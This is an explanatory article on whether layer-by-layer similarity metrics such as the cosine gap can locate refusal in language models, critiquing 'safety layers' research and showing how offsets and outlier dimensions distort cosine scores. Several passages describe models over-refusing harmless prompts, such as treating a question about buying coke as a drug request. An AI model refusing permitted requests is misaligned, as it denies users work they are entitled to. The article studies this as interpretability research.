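# Can representational similarity metrics locate safety behavior in specific layers of a language model?

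## What it means to locate refusal in a layer

Developers train large language models, the neural networks behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse some requests, including requests for instructions on building a bomb. A model processes each prompt through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96), and each layer represents the prompt as long lists of numbers. To find where refusal arises, researchers often run harmful and harmless prompts through a model, record the numbers at every layer, and compute a representational similarity metric, a score for how alike the two groups are. The scores plotted against layer number form a layer profile. Researchers then name the layer or band of layers where the two groups diverge as the site of refusal. One band of middle layers has been named "safety layers" on this basis.

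If refusal were located in a few layers, developers could monitor those layers for problems or protect them during further training. Whether the inference to specific layers holds depends on what a layer does and on what "in a layer" means.

### Layers and the residual stream

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector for each one. From then on every token position has its own running vector. Nearly all current chat models are transformers, and a transformer layer changes that vector in two steps. An attention module brings in information from the vectors at earlier positions. Then a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on each position separately, computes something from the result. In the standard design neither step overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there:

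new state = old state + attention output + MLP output

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage et al., 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. It has hundreds of coordinates in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. Its value at one layer and token position for a given prompt is an activation. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the activation at a position into a probability for every token that could come next.

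Unrolling the update, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, do, shows that the activation after layer 12 is the original token vector plus 24 further terms, one from each attention module and one from each MLP so far. (The formula leaves out a normalization step that rescales the vector before each module uses it.)

Whatever layer 5 adds to the residual stream is still in the vector at layer 20, unless a layer in between cancels it. That may well happen, since Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components clear out what earlier ones wrote. If the signal isn't cancelled, any later layer can pick it up, transform it or amplify it, as *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) points out. So a researcher who finds a trace of harmfulness at layer 20 knows that it arrived by layer 20, but not which layer added it.

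Papers can number layers differently. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, index the residual stream at the start of a layer, while Barez and colleagues index it at the end, so the same vector belongs to layer 13 in the first scheme and layer 12 in the second. This matters for claims about a single layer but hardly affects those about a wide band.

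Some recent models also do not use the simple sum. The model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) widens the residual stream into several parallel streams, four in the Flash version, and mixes them between layers. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026) reports that this mixing is modest and happens mostly in early layers. The model in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) instead uses a weighted sum of earlier layer outputs, with weights that it computes separately for each token. In such models, "the activation at layer 12" is ambiguous unless one specifies the stream or combination. The Llama, Qwen, Yi and Gemma chat models that Arditi and colleagues studied use the simple sum.

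### The last token of the prompt

Training on a huge body of text yields a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Developers then train it further on conversations to produce a chat model, or instruction-tuned model. Models often learn to refuse at this stage. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual training data as a mix of ordinary prompts with normal answers and harmful prompts with refusals. The refusals can make up as little as 5 percent of the mix and still produce safe responses to most harmful prompts.

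A language model receives a conversation as a single string of tokens, as Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains. The chat template uses special markers to show where the user's turn begins and ends and, in many models, where the reply starts. These markers can differ even between models built from the same base model, such as Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B. If the marker that opens the reply is missing, a model that expects one may continue the user's message instead of answering it. Arditi and colleagues call the template tokens that follow the user's request "post-instruction tokens".

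Researchers usually read activations at the last token of the prompt, which *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, by Zhao, Huang and colleagues, describes as the convention. In these models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last position can draw on the whole prompt. The model also computes the first token of its reply from that position, and a refusal tends to show in the opening words. The last token is also easier to compare across prompts, because the template ends the same way however much their length and wording differ. According to *COSMIC* (2025), a related reason to read post-instruction tokens is that they carry less of the request's specific content.

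If the final token is the same template marker for every prompt, its vectors for harmful and harmless prompts are identical at layer zero, at least in models that do not add position information to the token vectors. Any difference at this position in later layers comes from earlier tokens through attention, and it may have existed at those tokens for several layers already. A layer number is therefore an incomplete location without a token position. Zhao and colleagues accordingly treat the last token of the user's own request as a separate place to look.

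### Refusal and contrast sets

Refusal can be partial, and researchers measure it in different ways. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) sort replies by hand into full compliance, full refusal, and partial refusal, where the model declines and then answers anyway, or answers only some of the question. Arditi and colleagues count a reply as a refusal if it contains a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry". This is quick but doesn't check whether the rest of the reply is harmful, so they also use a second model to judge safety.

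Models also refuse prompts they should answer, which is called over-refusal or, by Röttger and colleagues, exaggerated safety. In one of their examples, a Llama 2 chat model treated "Where can I buy a can of coke?" as a request for illegal drugs. Lu and colleagues give the example of a programmer who wants to kill a Python process, meaning stop a program. Harmfulness and refusal normally go together, but in over-refusal the model refuses a harmless prompt. This helps researchers distinguish layers where activations track harmfulness from layers where they track refusal, since the two may differ.

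To look for either one, a researcher needs contrast sets, two groups of prompts whose activations can be compared. Arditi and colleagues take harmful instructions from other researchers' safety-testing datasets and harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. They use 128 prompts of each kind to extract directions and 32 to choose among them. These groups inevitably differ in much besides harmfulness. Röttger and colleagues match their groups more closely. They wrote 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones in vocabulary, then made minimal edits to get 200 unsafe counterparts, so that "kill a Python process" is paired with "kill a person".

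### Directions, probes and AUROC

The simplest way to summarize the difference between two contrast sets is to subtract their averages. At one layer and one token position, the difference-in-means direction is

r = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts)

The result is a vector with as many coordinates as the residual stream. It points from one average to the other, and its length is the distance between them. Each combination of layer and position has its own vector, so a 32-layer model read at five positions yields 160. A researcher who wants a single "refusal direction" has to choose one of them. Arditi and colleagues keep the vector that best suppresses refusal when they remove it and best induces refusal when they add it, with little other change to the model's behavior.

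A linear probe is a classifier trained on activations to predict a property of the prompt, here whether it is harmful. It multiplies each coordinate of the activation by a learned weight and adds the results into a score, where a high score means "harmful". Using the coordinates of the difference-in-means direction as the weights gives a rough probe without further training.

If activations have 4,096 coordinates and the training set has 256 prompts, a linear probe can almost always fit the labels perfectly, even if the labels are random. Researchers therefore score probes on prompts not used in training. As another check, Barez and colleagues recommend training a second probe on random labels to see how much better the real one does.

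A common score for a probe is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Google's tutorial page *Classification* explains it as the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. Suppose a probe scores three harmful prompts 5, 3 and 2, and three harmless prompts 4, 1 and 0. The harmful prompt scores higher in seven of the nine harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78.

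AUROC depends only on how a probe ranks the prompts. Once every harmful prompt ranks above every harmless one, AUROC is 1.0 and stays there even if the two groups move further apart. If a probe's AUROC reaches 1.0 at layer 6 and stays there through the last layer, it gives no reason to prefer layer 12 to layer 20.

### Four meanings of "refusal is in layer 12"

Saying that refusal is located in layer 12 can mean that harmfulness can be read from the activations at layer 12, that layer 12 first writes that information into the activations, that intervening at layer 12 changes whether the model refuses, or that protecting layer 12's weights during later training preserves refusal. Some of these claims can be true while others are false, as a hypothetical model illustrates.

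Suppose a chat model has 24 layers and receives a harmful request. At the last token, layer 6 adds a faint component that it does not add for harmless requests; call this the harm signal. Layers 7, 8 and 9 each add more of it, each computing it independently from the earlier tokens. Layer 10 takes the harm signal as input and, if the signal is strong, adds a separate component that favors an opening such as "I can't help with that". Layers 11 and 12 also add to the harm signal, but no later layer uses it, and it fades from layer 13 on. Layer 17 amplifies the component that layer 10 added. Further training on ordinary conversations changes layer 17's weights more than those of any other layer.

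| What the sentence may mean | How a researcher could check | Answer in the invented model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness can be read there | Train a probe at each layer and find where the two groups are easiest to separate | Layer 12 |
| The signal is first written there | Find the earliest layer whose own output contains the signal | Layer 6 |
| Intervening there changes refusal | Erase the harm signal after one layer at a time and see whether the model still refuses | Layer 9 |
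| Protecting the weights there preserves refusal | Hold one layer's weights fixed during further training and count refusals afterward | Layer 17 |

Erasing the harm signal after layer 12, where it is clearest, has no effect on refusal because layer 10 has already used it. Erasing it after layer 6 has little effect because the next three layers restore it. A developer who froze layer 9 because of the intervention result would still lose refusals, since the damage happens at layer 17.

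Real networks are messier than this, which mostly makes localization harder. Barez and colleagues note that a transformer can hold the same information in many components at once, so even a component with a strong effect on behavior may be a small part of the mechanism. They also note that "localisation" can mean finding where something is most decodable or where it has the most causal influence. Decodable information may be left over from earlier processing and unused by later computation, like the harm signal at layer 12 above. Even a well-tested mechanism doesn't guarantee control over the behavior, which is one reason to separate the claim about intervening from the claim about protecting weights.

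Similarity scores bear most directly on what can be read from a layer's activations, because a researcher computes them from activations alone, without altering the model or looking at its reply. They are still an approximate measure. A probe is fitted to find the direction that best separates the groups, while a similarity score pools all the coordinates, so it can miss a difference confined to a few directions that a probe would catch. The score can also change because the prompts differ in topic or style.

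If a signal can be read after layer 12, it must have been written at layer 12 or earlier, though perhaps at a different token. Reading puts no similar limit on where intervening would change refusal or where protecting would preserve it. Those claims need experiments that change the model by removing a component of the activations (ablation), swapping in activations from another run (patching) or freezing weights. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend using probes to generate hypotheses for causal tests. A similarity score is blunter than a probe, so it too should initially be treated as no more than a source of hypotheses. Only those experiments can show how often the layers it singles out also write the signal, change refusal under intervention or preserve it when protected.

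## The cosine gap and the claim of safety layers

The term "safety layers" comes from *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (Shen Li, Yao and colleagues, 2024). The paper reports that each of four chat models has a short run of consecutive layers that is crucial for distinguishing malicious queries from normal ones. The search for these layers starts with cosine similarity, probably the simplest score for comparing two activations.

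### Cosine similarity

The cosine similarity of two vectors x and y is

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (|x| |y|)

The dot product x · y multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the results, and |x| is the length of x. Dividing the dot product by both lengths gives the cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between the vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a dot product of 24 and a length of 5 each, so their cosine is 24/25, or 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees. Doubling the first vector to (6, 8) doesn't change the cosine. If the activations for harmful prompts differed from those for harmless prompts only in being longer, cosine similarity would not detect the difference.

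Some researchers report angles instead of cosines, and the conversion is nonlinear. When the cosine falls from 0.9 to 0.8, the angle widens by 11 degrees, but a fall from 0.5 to 0.4 widens it by only 6. The same activations can therefore give layer profiles of different shapes, depending on which measure is used.

The cosine similarity between two prompts' activations is hard to interpret without a baseline. A question about baking and a request for malware will have different activations at most layers, but so will a question about baking and one about tax law. The cosine gap accounts for this by taking the average similarity between two harmless prompts and subtracting the average similarity between a harmless prompt and a harmful one. If the gap is positive, harmful prompts are, on average, less similar to harmless prompts than harmless prompts are to each other.

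### Measuring the gap layer by layer

Shen Li and colleagues studied four small models: Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Llama-2-7b-chat, gemma-2b-it and Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct. They put 100 harmless and 100 malicious queries into the same Alpaca-style template and recorded the activation at the last position after every layer. Then they drew 500 random pairs of harmless queries and 500 of one harmless and one malicious query. At each layer, they computed the cosine similarity of every pair and compared the two kinds of pair by their mean difference in angle.

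The four layer profiles have roughly the same shape. In the first few layers, the two kinds of pair are about equally similar, so the gap is close to zero. The gap starts to widen somewhere in the middle of the network and levels off some layers later. The same analysis showed no visible gap in the base models of the two Llamas and Gemma. (Phi-3's base model isn't public.) Shen Li and colleagues conclude that the safety layers are a product of alignment, the training that teaches a model to refuse.

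The flat start is weaker evidence than it looks because the method partly guarantees it. Every query ends with the same template token, so the gap at layer zero is exactly zero, and it can open only after attention has carried information from the query to that token. A model's activations might encode something alarming at the word "bomb" in layer 2 and still show no gap at the last token until layer 8.

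The base-model comparison also fits a more modest claim, that alignment strengthens or redirects an existing difference between harmful and benign prompts rather than creating the layers that detect it. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that linear probes trained on three other base models distinguished the two kinds of prompt with AUROCs of 0.907 to 0.944, not far below the 0.946 to 0.976 in the corresponding chat models. So a base model may well contain the distinction without showing a visible cosine gap.

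The 500 pairs are also limited evidence because they all come from the same 200 queries. One hundred harmless queries form only 4,950 distinct pairs, and combining them with 100 malicious ones gives 10,000 more. Drawing more pairs reduces the noise from random pairing, but not the uncertainty from the choice of queries. A smooth curve with narrow error bars shows that re-pairing the same 200 queries would give much the same result, but a different 200 queries might give a different one.

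### Setting the boundaries by scaling weights

Shen Li and colleagues take the gap as confirmation that safety layers exist, but they say it locates those layers only imprecisely. They use the range it gives as a starting point and set the boundaries with an experiment that changes the model.

The experiment measures over-refusal, which the paper calls over-rejection. The researchers assembled 721 harmless queries that sound alarming, such as "How to kill the process?", and counted how many the model refused. They then multiplied the weights of a range of layers by a constant greater than 1 and counted again. If those layers make the model cautious, strengthening them should make it refuse more.

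They extended the range one layer at a time to find where the band ends. They treated an added layer as part of the band if refusals rose, and as unrelated to safety if refusals fell, reasoning that strengthening unrelated weights dilutes the effect of the relevant ones. The boundary is where refusals peak, and they found the boundary at the other end the same way. Constants below 1 instead made the models less safe.

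In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, scaling layers 7 to 12 by 1.2 also reduced the number of malicious queries the model answered from 29 to 9. This matters because the 721 queries are all harmless, so the count of refusals alone might only reflect greater sensitivity to alarming verbs. The result isn't conclusive, because a model that had become more inclined to refuse everything would also answer fewer malicious queries.

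These are the final bands:

| Model | Layers in the model | Safety layers | Share of all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 32 | 6–12 | 22% |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 32 | 6–14 | 28% |
| gemma-2b-it | 18 | 6–11 | 33% |
| Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct | 32 | 11–15 | 16% |

"Middle layers" is a loose description, since in three of the four models the band ends before the halfway point.

Cosine similarity provided a starting point for the search, but the scaling experiment determined where the band of layers started and ended. The evidence for these boundaries is therefore causal, unlike the evidence from the cosine gap, and the paper does not prove that cosine similarity alone can locate refusal.

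Scaling is still a blunt intervention. Multiplying every matrix in a layer by 1.2 can increase the layer's output by considerably more than 20 percent, because information passes through several matrices in a row. The two attention matrices that carry information from one token to another together contribute a factor of 1.44. Scaling also changes which tokens the attention module draws on, and it gives every later layer an input unlike any it received in training. Any of these effects could cause a rise in refusals.

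The search also assumes that the safety layers form one contiguous block. If they were layers 4 and 20, extending a range layer by layer would be a poor way to find them. *SLDR* (2026), a method for restoring safety after harmful training, uses a signed version of the scaling test to distinguish layers that raise refusal when strengthened from layers that lower it. A falling count may therefore mean that the added layer works against refusal, not that it dilutes the others. Zongmin Li, Su and colleagues (2026) applied the two-stage procedure to the same four models in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* and could not identify the safety layers in any of them.

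### What the gap measures

A short calculation shows what the cosine gap depends on. Rescaling every activation at a given layer to length 1 leaves all the cosines unchanged and makes each one a dot product. We write a for the average of the rescaled harmless activations and b for the average of the rescaled harmful ones.

For two prompts drawn independently, the average of the dot products equals the dot product of the averages. Two random harmless prompts therefore have an expected similarity of a · a, and a harmless prompt and a harmful one have an expected similarity of a · b. (Excluding pairs of a prompt with itself shifts the first figure by about 0.01 at most when there are 100 prompts.) Subtracting gives

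cosine gap = a · a − a · b = a · (a − b)

So the gap depends only on two averages, and a researcher could compute it from them without drawing any pairs. The vector a − b runs from the harmful average to the harmless one, and its dot product with a keeps only the part that lies along a. The gap is therefore not the distance between the averages, since any difference perpendicular to a contributes nothing.

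Two sets can be perfectly separable and have no cosine gap. Suppose activations have three coordinates. Half the harmless prompts are at (0.8, 0, 0.6) and half at (0.8, 0, −0.6), while all the harmful prompts are at (0.8, 0.6, 0). All these vectors have length 1. The second coordinate is 0 for every harmless prompt and 0.6 for every harmful one, so it separates the sets perfectly. But the average cosine similarity between two harmless prompts is 0.64, the same as between a harmless prompt and a harmful one, so the gap is zero. It is still zero if the two averages are converted to angles, because equal cosines give equal angles.

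The gap can even be negative. If the harmless prompts are more spread out, at (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8), their average similarity to each other drops to 0.36, while their similarity to the harmful prompts is 0.48. This could easily happen with real contrast sets, because everyday instructions cover many more subjects than a typical list of harmful requests. So the size of the gap depends partly on how varied the harmless prompts are, which has nothing to do with refusal.

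Treating the harmful prompts as the baseline would give a different number, b · (b − a). In the first example it is 0.36 at the very layer where the original gap is zero. Averaging the two versions removes the dependence on the baseline:

(a · a + b · b) / 2 − a · b = |a − b|² / 2

The corrected score is the average similarity within each set, averaged over the two sets, minus the average similarity between the sets. It equals half the squared distance between the two means. In the first example, it is (0.64 + 1)/2 − 0.64 = 0.18, which is half of 0.6 squared. The vector b − a is the difference-in-means direction, calculated on activations of length 1, so the corrected score measures that vector's length.

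The corrected score can't be zero when a linear probe separates the rescaled activations perfectly, because the means of the two sets must then lie on opposite sides of the probe's boundary. But the size of the score is a poor guide to a probe's accuracy. If the sets differ by only 0.02 along one coordinate, but that coordinate never varies within a set, a probe can separate them without error and the score is 0.0002. Sets whose means are farther apart may still overlap a lot if each set is widely scattered.

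*Depth-Dependent Safety Geometry in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which concerns models that take images as well as text, uses a stricter definition of a gap. A layer is a candidate only if a safe and an unsafe input are further apart than two safe inputs and also further apart than two unsafe ones. In the notation above, both a · (a − b) and b · (b − a) must be positive. This guards against a gap that appears only because one set is tightly clustered, but it would also reject the layer in the first example, where the sets are perfectly separable.

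### Why a late gap may come from an early layer

Because the residual stream is a running sum, so is the difference between the harmful and harmless means, before any rescaling:

difference after layer 20 = difference after layer 8 + whatever layers 9 to 20 add to it

If layers 9 to 20 treat the two sets alike on average, the last term is zero, and the difference after layer 20 is exactly the difference after layer 8. The layer profile should then plateau. Layer 20 may have as large a gap as any other layer although it contributes nothing to the distinction. In real models, such a component can last until the final layer. When Lee and colleagues removed the refusal direction at that layer alone, refusals disappeared, so the direction must still have been present there.

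For this reason, the layer with the largest gap is a bad guess at where a model writes the information. The layer where the gap rises fastest is a better guess, because a rise means something has changed. For example, if only layer 8 writes the difference and the rest of the vector stays the same, the gap rises fastest at layer 8.

But the rest of the vector rarely stays the same, and a cosine depends on the whole vector. In a made-up model, for example, every activation has a component that all prompts share, and harmful prompts have an extra component perpendicular to it. Layer 8 writes the extra component. Layer 14 cancels half of the shared component and does nothing else.

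| After layer | Shared component | Extra component in harmful prompts | Cosine gap | Angular gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0° |
| 8 | 8 | 3 | 0.06 | 21° |
| 13 | 8 | 3 | 0.06 | 21° |
| 14 | 4 | 3 | 0.20 | 37° |
| 20 | 4 | 3 | 0.20 | 37° |

The gap is largest from layer 14 on. Its steepest rise in cosines is also at layer 14, which adds no information about harm, but its steepest rise in degrees is at layer 8, which is the correct layer. Researchers could therefore name different layers from the same activations, depending on whether they plotted cosines or angles. If layer 14 had doubled the shared component instead, the gap would have shrunk, and the layer would have seemed to erase a signal it had not changed. Real activations also have large shared components, which push all cosine similarities up.

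A researcher can avoid this problem by computing how much each layer adds to the difference between the unscaled means. This gives each layer's own contribution, at least in models with a simple residual sum. Even then, the steepest rise may occur at a layer that amplifies a weak signal from an earlier layer, or at one whose attention module copies a signal that other layers computed at an earlier token. At the last token, both look the same as a layer that detects harmfulness itself.

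### Reusing the recipe to study over-refusal

Researchers who study over-refusal have adopted the method, usually without the scaling stage. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, applied it to Llama3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They took normal prompts from Alpaca and malicious ones from jailbreak attacks (attempts to get around a model's safety training). They drew 500 pairs of each kind and compared activations at the last token, as in the original study. The profiles again start near zero, rise steeply in the middle layers and level off.

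Zhang and colleagues call the widening gap "direct evidence" of functioning safety layers, and they infer from its flat start that the lower layers "cannot identify malicious content". Shen Li and colleagues also treat such curves as confirmation that safety layers exist, and use the scaling stage only to find their exact boundaries. But a widening gap shows only that the two groups differ at the last token, not that those layers cause refusal. The claim about the lower layers doesn't follow from last-token activations, because the gap there would begin at or near zero even if earlier tokens already carried the information. The experiment does add evidence that the curve's shape recurs in Mistral and Qwen models.

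They then compared malicious prompts with three groups: other malicious prompts, normal prompts, and over-refusal prompts, which are harmless but tend to be refused by models. Over-refusal prompts were more similar to malicious prompts than normal prompts were. If o is the average for over-refusal prompts, this means that b · o is greater than b · a. To find out whether over-refusal prompts are closer to malicious prompts than to normal ones, we would need to compare b · o with a · o. The classifiers that Zhang and colleagues trained on normal and malicious prompts are more informative here, because they tended to classify over-refusal prompts as malicious. Neither result shows what over-refusal and malicious prompts have in common. The model may judge both to be harmful, or they may just share alarming vocabulary.

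Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, use a more careful version of the method to decide which layers to train when reducing over-refusal in two Llama 2 chat models and Gemma-7B-it. They compute the corrected score, which includes both within-set similarities. Their stated aim is to find where the separation emerges, so they look for where the score grows instead of where it is largest. They fix the block's length at about a third of the model's layers and choose the position with the highest average growth per layer.

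This avoids two of the problems above, but it doesn't locate the rise very precisely. The layer-to-layer growth across a block adds up to the score at the last layer minus the score at the first, so the rule compares only the two ends of each block. In a 32-layer model, a block has about 11 layers. If a single layer in the middle of the network caused the whole rise, ten different blocks would tie for first place. Chen and colleagues also chose the width of the band in advance, so it can't be evidence that safety occupies a third of the network.

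They also exclude over-refusal prompts from the selection, on the grounds that the model already misjudges them. This keeps misjudged prompts out of the two reference groups, but it also removes prompts that could help determine what the chosen layers represent. The model refuses nearly all the harmful prompts in ordinary contrast sets and answers nearly all the harmless ones, so growth in the score may reflect recognition of harm, preparation to refuse, or both. Over-refusal prompts could be used to distinguish these explanations, since they should resemble the harmless group in layers that represent harmfulness and the harmful group in layers that represent the coming refusal.

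Chen and colleagues plotted last-token activations from Llama-2-7B-Chat in two dimensions and found that harmful and over-refusal prompts look distinct at layer 13 but increasingly overlap in deeper layers. A two-dimensional plot can hide separation in other directions, so the overlap may be less complete than it appears. Still, this pattern is what we would expect if the middle layers distinguished harmful requests from merely alarming ones and the later layers mostly reflected the decision to refuse. A score computed only from harmful and ordinary harmless prompts could be high in both the middle and later layers.

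## How a shared offset and a few large dimensions distort cosine scores

Cosine similarity depends on the angle between two vectors, measured from the origin. If a model's activations all share one large component, they lie together far from the origin, so the angle between any two is small and their cosine similarity is high. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026), which examines a method for splitting activations into interpretable parts, calls this the "galaxy-far-away effect", because two stars at opposite ends of a distant galaxy appear at almost the same point in our sky.

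Cosine scores can therefore change from layer to layer when only the shared offset changes, as in the earlier example where layer 14 halved it. A few coordinates with very large or variable values can also distort the scores.

### Anisotropy

Anisotropy is the tendency of activations to point in similar directions, whatever the input. Kawin Ethayarajh defined it in 2019 as the expected cosine similarity between two randomly chosen words. Timkey and van Schijndel's *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) recounts Ethayarajh's finding that any two words had almost perfect cosine similarity in the last layer of GPT-2. In late layers, two uses of the same word were hardly more similar than two random words.

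For comparison, *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) plots the cosines of random vectors spread evenly around the origin. These cosines get closer to zero as the number of coordinates d grows. Their typical size is 1/√d, which is 0.25 for 16 coordinates and 0.016 for 4,096, so even an average cosine of 0.2 would be high for a chat model with 4,096-coordinate vectors.

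Recent models are far above that. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) measured anisotropy at one selected layer in each of twelve models and found values from 0.491 in instruction-tuned Mistral 7B to 0.997 in base Gemma-3 1B. A cosine of 0.95 between a harmful and a harmless prompt would be unusually high in the first model and unusually low in the second.

A correction for anisotropy has to change the activations before the cosines are computed. Subtracting the anisotropy from every score leaves the cosine gap unchanged, because the gap is the difference between two average cosines and both fall by the same amount. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* likewise warns that linear normalization doesn't solve the problem.

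### What each coordinate contributes

Since the dot product is a sum over coordinates, each coordinate i contributes its own term, uᵢvᵢ / (|u| |v|), to a cosine.

Timkey and van Schijndel used this to find the source of anisotropy. They ran Wikipedia text through GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, each with 12 layers and 768 coordinates per token. At every layer, they drew 500,000 random pairs of tokens and averaged each coordinate's term over the pairs. They did the same for Word2Vec and GloVe, two older systems that give each word a single fixed vector. If all 768 coordinates contributed equally, each would supply about 0.13 percent of the total.

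| Model and layer | Average cosine of random pairs | Share from the largest coordinate | Share from the largest three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 97.2% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 88.9% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 94.5% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Word2Vec | 0.130 | 3.1% | 7.7% |
| GloVe | 0.104 | 10.5% | 29.6% |

In XLNet's last layer, the dominant coordinate had an average value of 180, while the others averaged −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed the five coordinates that contributed most to anisotropy, it fell to 0.25 or less in every layer of every model. They call these coordinates "rogue dimensions", and later work mostly calls them outlier dimensions.

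Cosine scores with a high average can still be informative if the smaller coordinates determine which pairs score higher than others. Timkey and van Schijndel recomputed the cosines without the top coordinates and measured how much of the variation in the original scores the new ones explained. In the earliest layers of most of the models, the new scores explained nearly all of it. With one coordinate removed, they explained only 3 percent in XLNet's last layer and 5 percent in BERT's layer 11. In GPT-2's last layer, they explained 82 percent with one coordinate removed, but 23 percent with three removed. One to three coordinates therefore largely determined the late-layer cosines in these models.

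Those coordinates mattered much less to the models' predictions. Timkey and van Schijndel set each coordinate to zero in turn and measured how much the predicted probabilities for the next or missing token changed. In GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the coordinates that dominated the cosines had almost no effect. The mismatch was milder in BERT. The dominant coordinates were especially sensitive to periods and to the first position in the text. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, pairs of first-position tokens had an average cosine above 0.99, compared with 0.62 in GPT-2 and 0.56 in RoBERTa for pairs of tokens elsewhere.

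### Massive activations in current models

Current models have extreme values too, as GPT-2 and its contemporaries did. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun et al., 2024) defines a massive activation as a single number in a residual stream vector that exceeds 100 and is roughly 1,000 or more times the median magnitude. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest is around 2,600 and the median is 0.2. All of this model's massive activations are in the same two coordinates.

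Massive activations also occur at only a few tokens, which vary by model. In LLaMA2-13B, they occur only at the first token. In LLaMA2-7B and its chat version, they occur at the first token and the first period or newline. In LLaMA2-70B and Mistral-7B, they also occur at other delimiters and at words such as "and" and "of". According to *House of Cards* (2024), Mistral-7B's massive activations occur at the first period, but move to the special marker at the start of the text if there is one. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) therefore tests every model with and without the marker.

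Newer models follow a similar pattern. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Shangwen Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) placed every token in the vocabulary of several Llama and Qwen models in first position. In Llama 3 8B, 99.8 percent of these tokens developed massive activations. In Qwen3 8B, which has 36 layers, massive activations appear at layer 7 and persist until the last two layers cancel them. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) traced massive activations to a single early MLP in each of six models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Once a token has massive activations, its vector is nearly constant. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that after layer 7 of Qwen3-4B, the first token's vector barely changes between inputs or between layers.

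The last token of a prompt is usually unaffected, but it is worth checking because many chat templates end in a newline. The problem does affect averages over tokens. *Depth-Dependent Safety Geometry in Vision-Language Models* compares safe and unsafe inputs through "pooled" activations, which combine a whole input into one vector. If a researcher pools by averaging, a value of 2,600 at one token adds 52 to the average for a 50-token prompt and 26 for a 100-token prompt. The offset then depends on prompt length, and it is present in some layers but not others.

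Averaging also has a subtler effect. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) derives an approximation for two texts of m and n tokens:

average cosine ≈ 1 − (ρ/2)(1/m + 1/n)

where ρ is the noise in a single token's vector divided by the shared component, both measured as squared lengths. With ρ = 1, two 10-token prompts score about 0.90 and two 40-token prompts about 0.975, whatever they say. Longer texts look more alike because averaging removes more of their noise.

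Last-token activations have an offset of their own, since they all contain whatever the shared template token contributes.

### The same difference at four offsets

A made-up example shows how much an offset can matter. Suppose an activation has 101 coordinates. For each prompt, 100 of them contain random noise with a variance of 1, and the last is always 50. In harmful prompts, one of the noise coordinates is also shifted by 3, so the squared distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts is 9.

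The average squared length is 50² + 100 = 2,600 for a harmless activation and 2,609 for a harmful one. In the dot product of two different prompts the noise cancels on average, which leaves 2,500. The expected cosines are therefore about

two harmless prompts: 2,500 / 2,600 ≈ 0.9615

a harmless and a harmful prompt: 2,500 / √(2,600 × 2,609) ≈ 0.9599

The cosine gap is only 0.0017. Now subtract the grand mean, the average over all prompts, from every activation. If there are equally many harmful and harmless prompts, the coordinate that was 50 becomes 0, and the class averages are at +1.5 and −1.5 on the shifted coordinate. The average squared length falls to 100 + 2.25, and the expected cosines become

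same class: 2.25 / 102.25 ≈ +0.022

different classes: −2.25 / 102.25 ≈ −0.022

The gap is now 0.044, about 26 times as large. (The minus sign doesn't mean that harmful and harmless prompts are opposites. Subtracting the midpoint always puts the two averages on opposite sides of the origin.)

The larger number is less of an improvement than it seems, because the scatter among individual pairs also grows, from about 0.005 to about 0.1. Within one layer, centering hardly makes the classes easier to tell apart. It matters when someone compares layers. Suppose the noise and the class difference are the same at every depth and only the offset changes:

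| Layer | Offset | Cosine, harmless with harmful | Cosine gap | Gap in degrees | Cosine gap after centering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 0.990 | 0.0004 | 0.2° | 0.044 |
| 10 | 50 | 0.960 | 0.0017 | 0.3° | 0.044 |
| 15 | 20 | 0.793 | 0.0071 | 0.7° | 0.044 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.489 | 0.0109 | 0.7° | 0.044 |
| 25 | 50 | 0.960 | 0.0017 | 0.3° | 0.044 |

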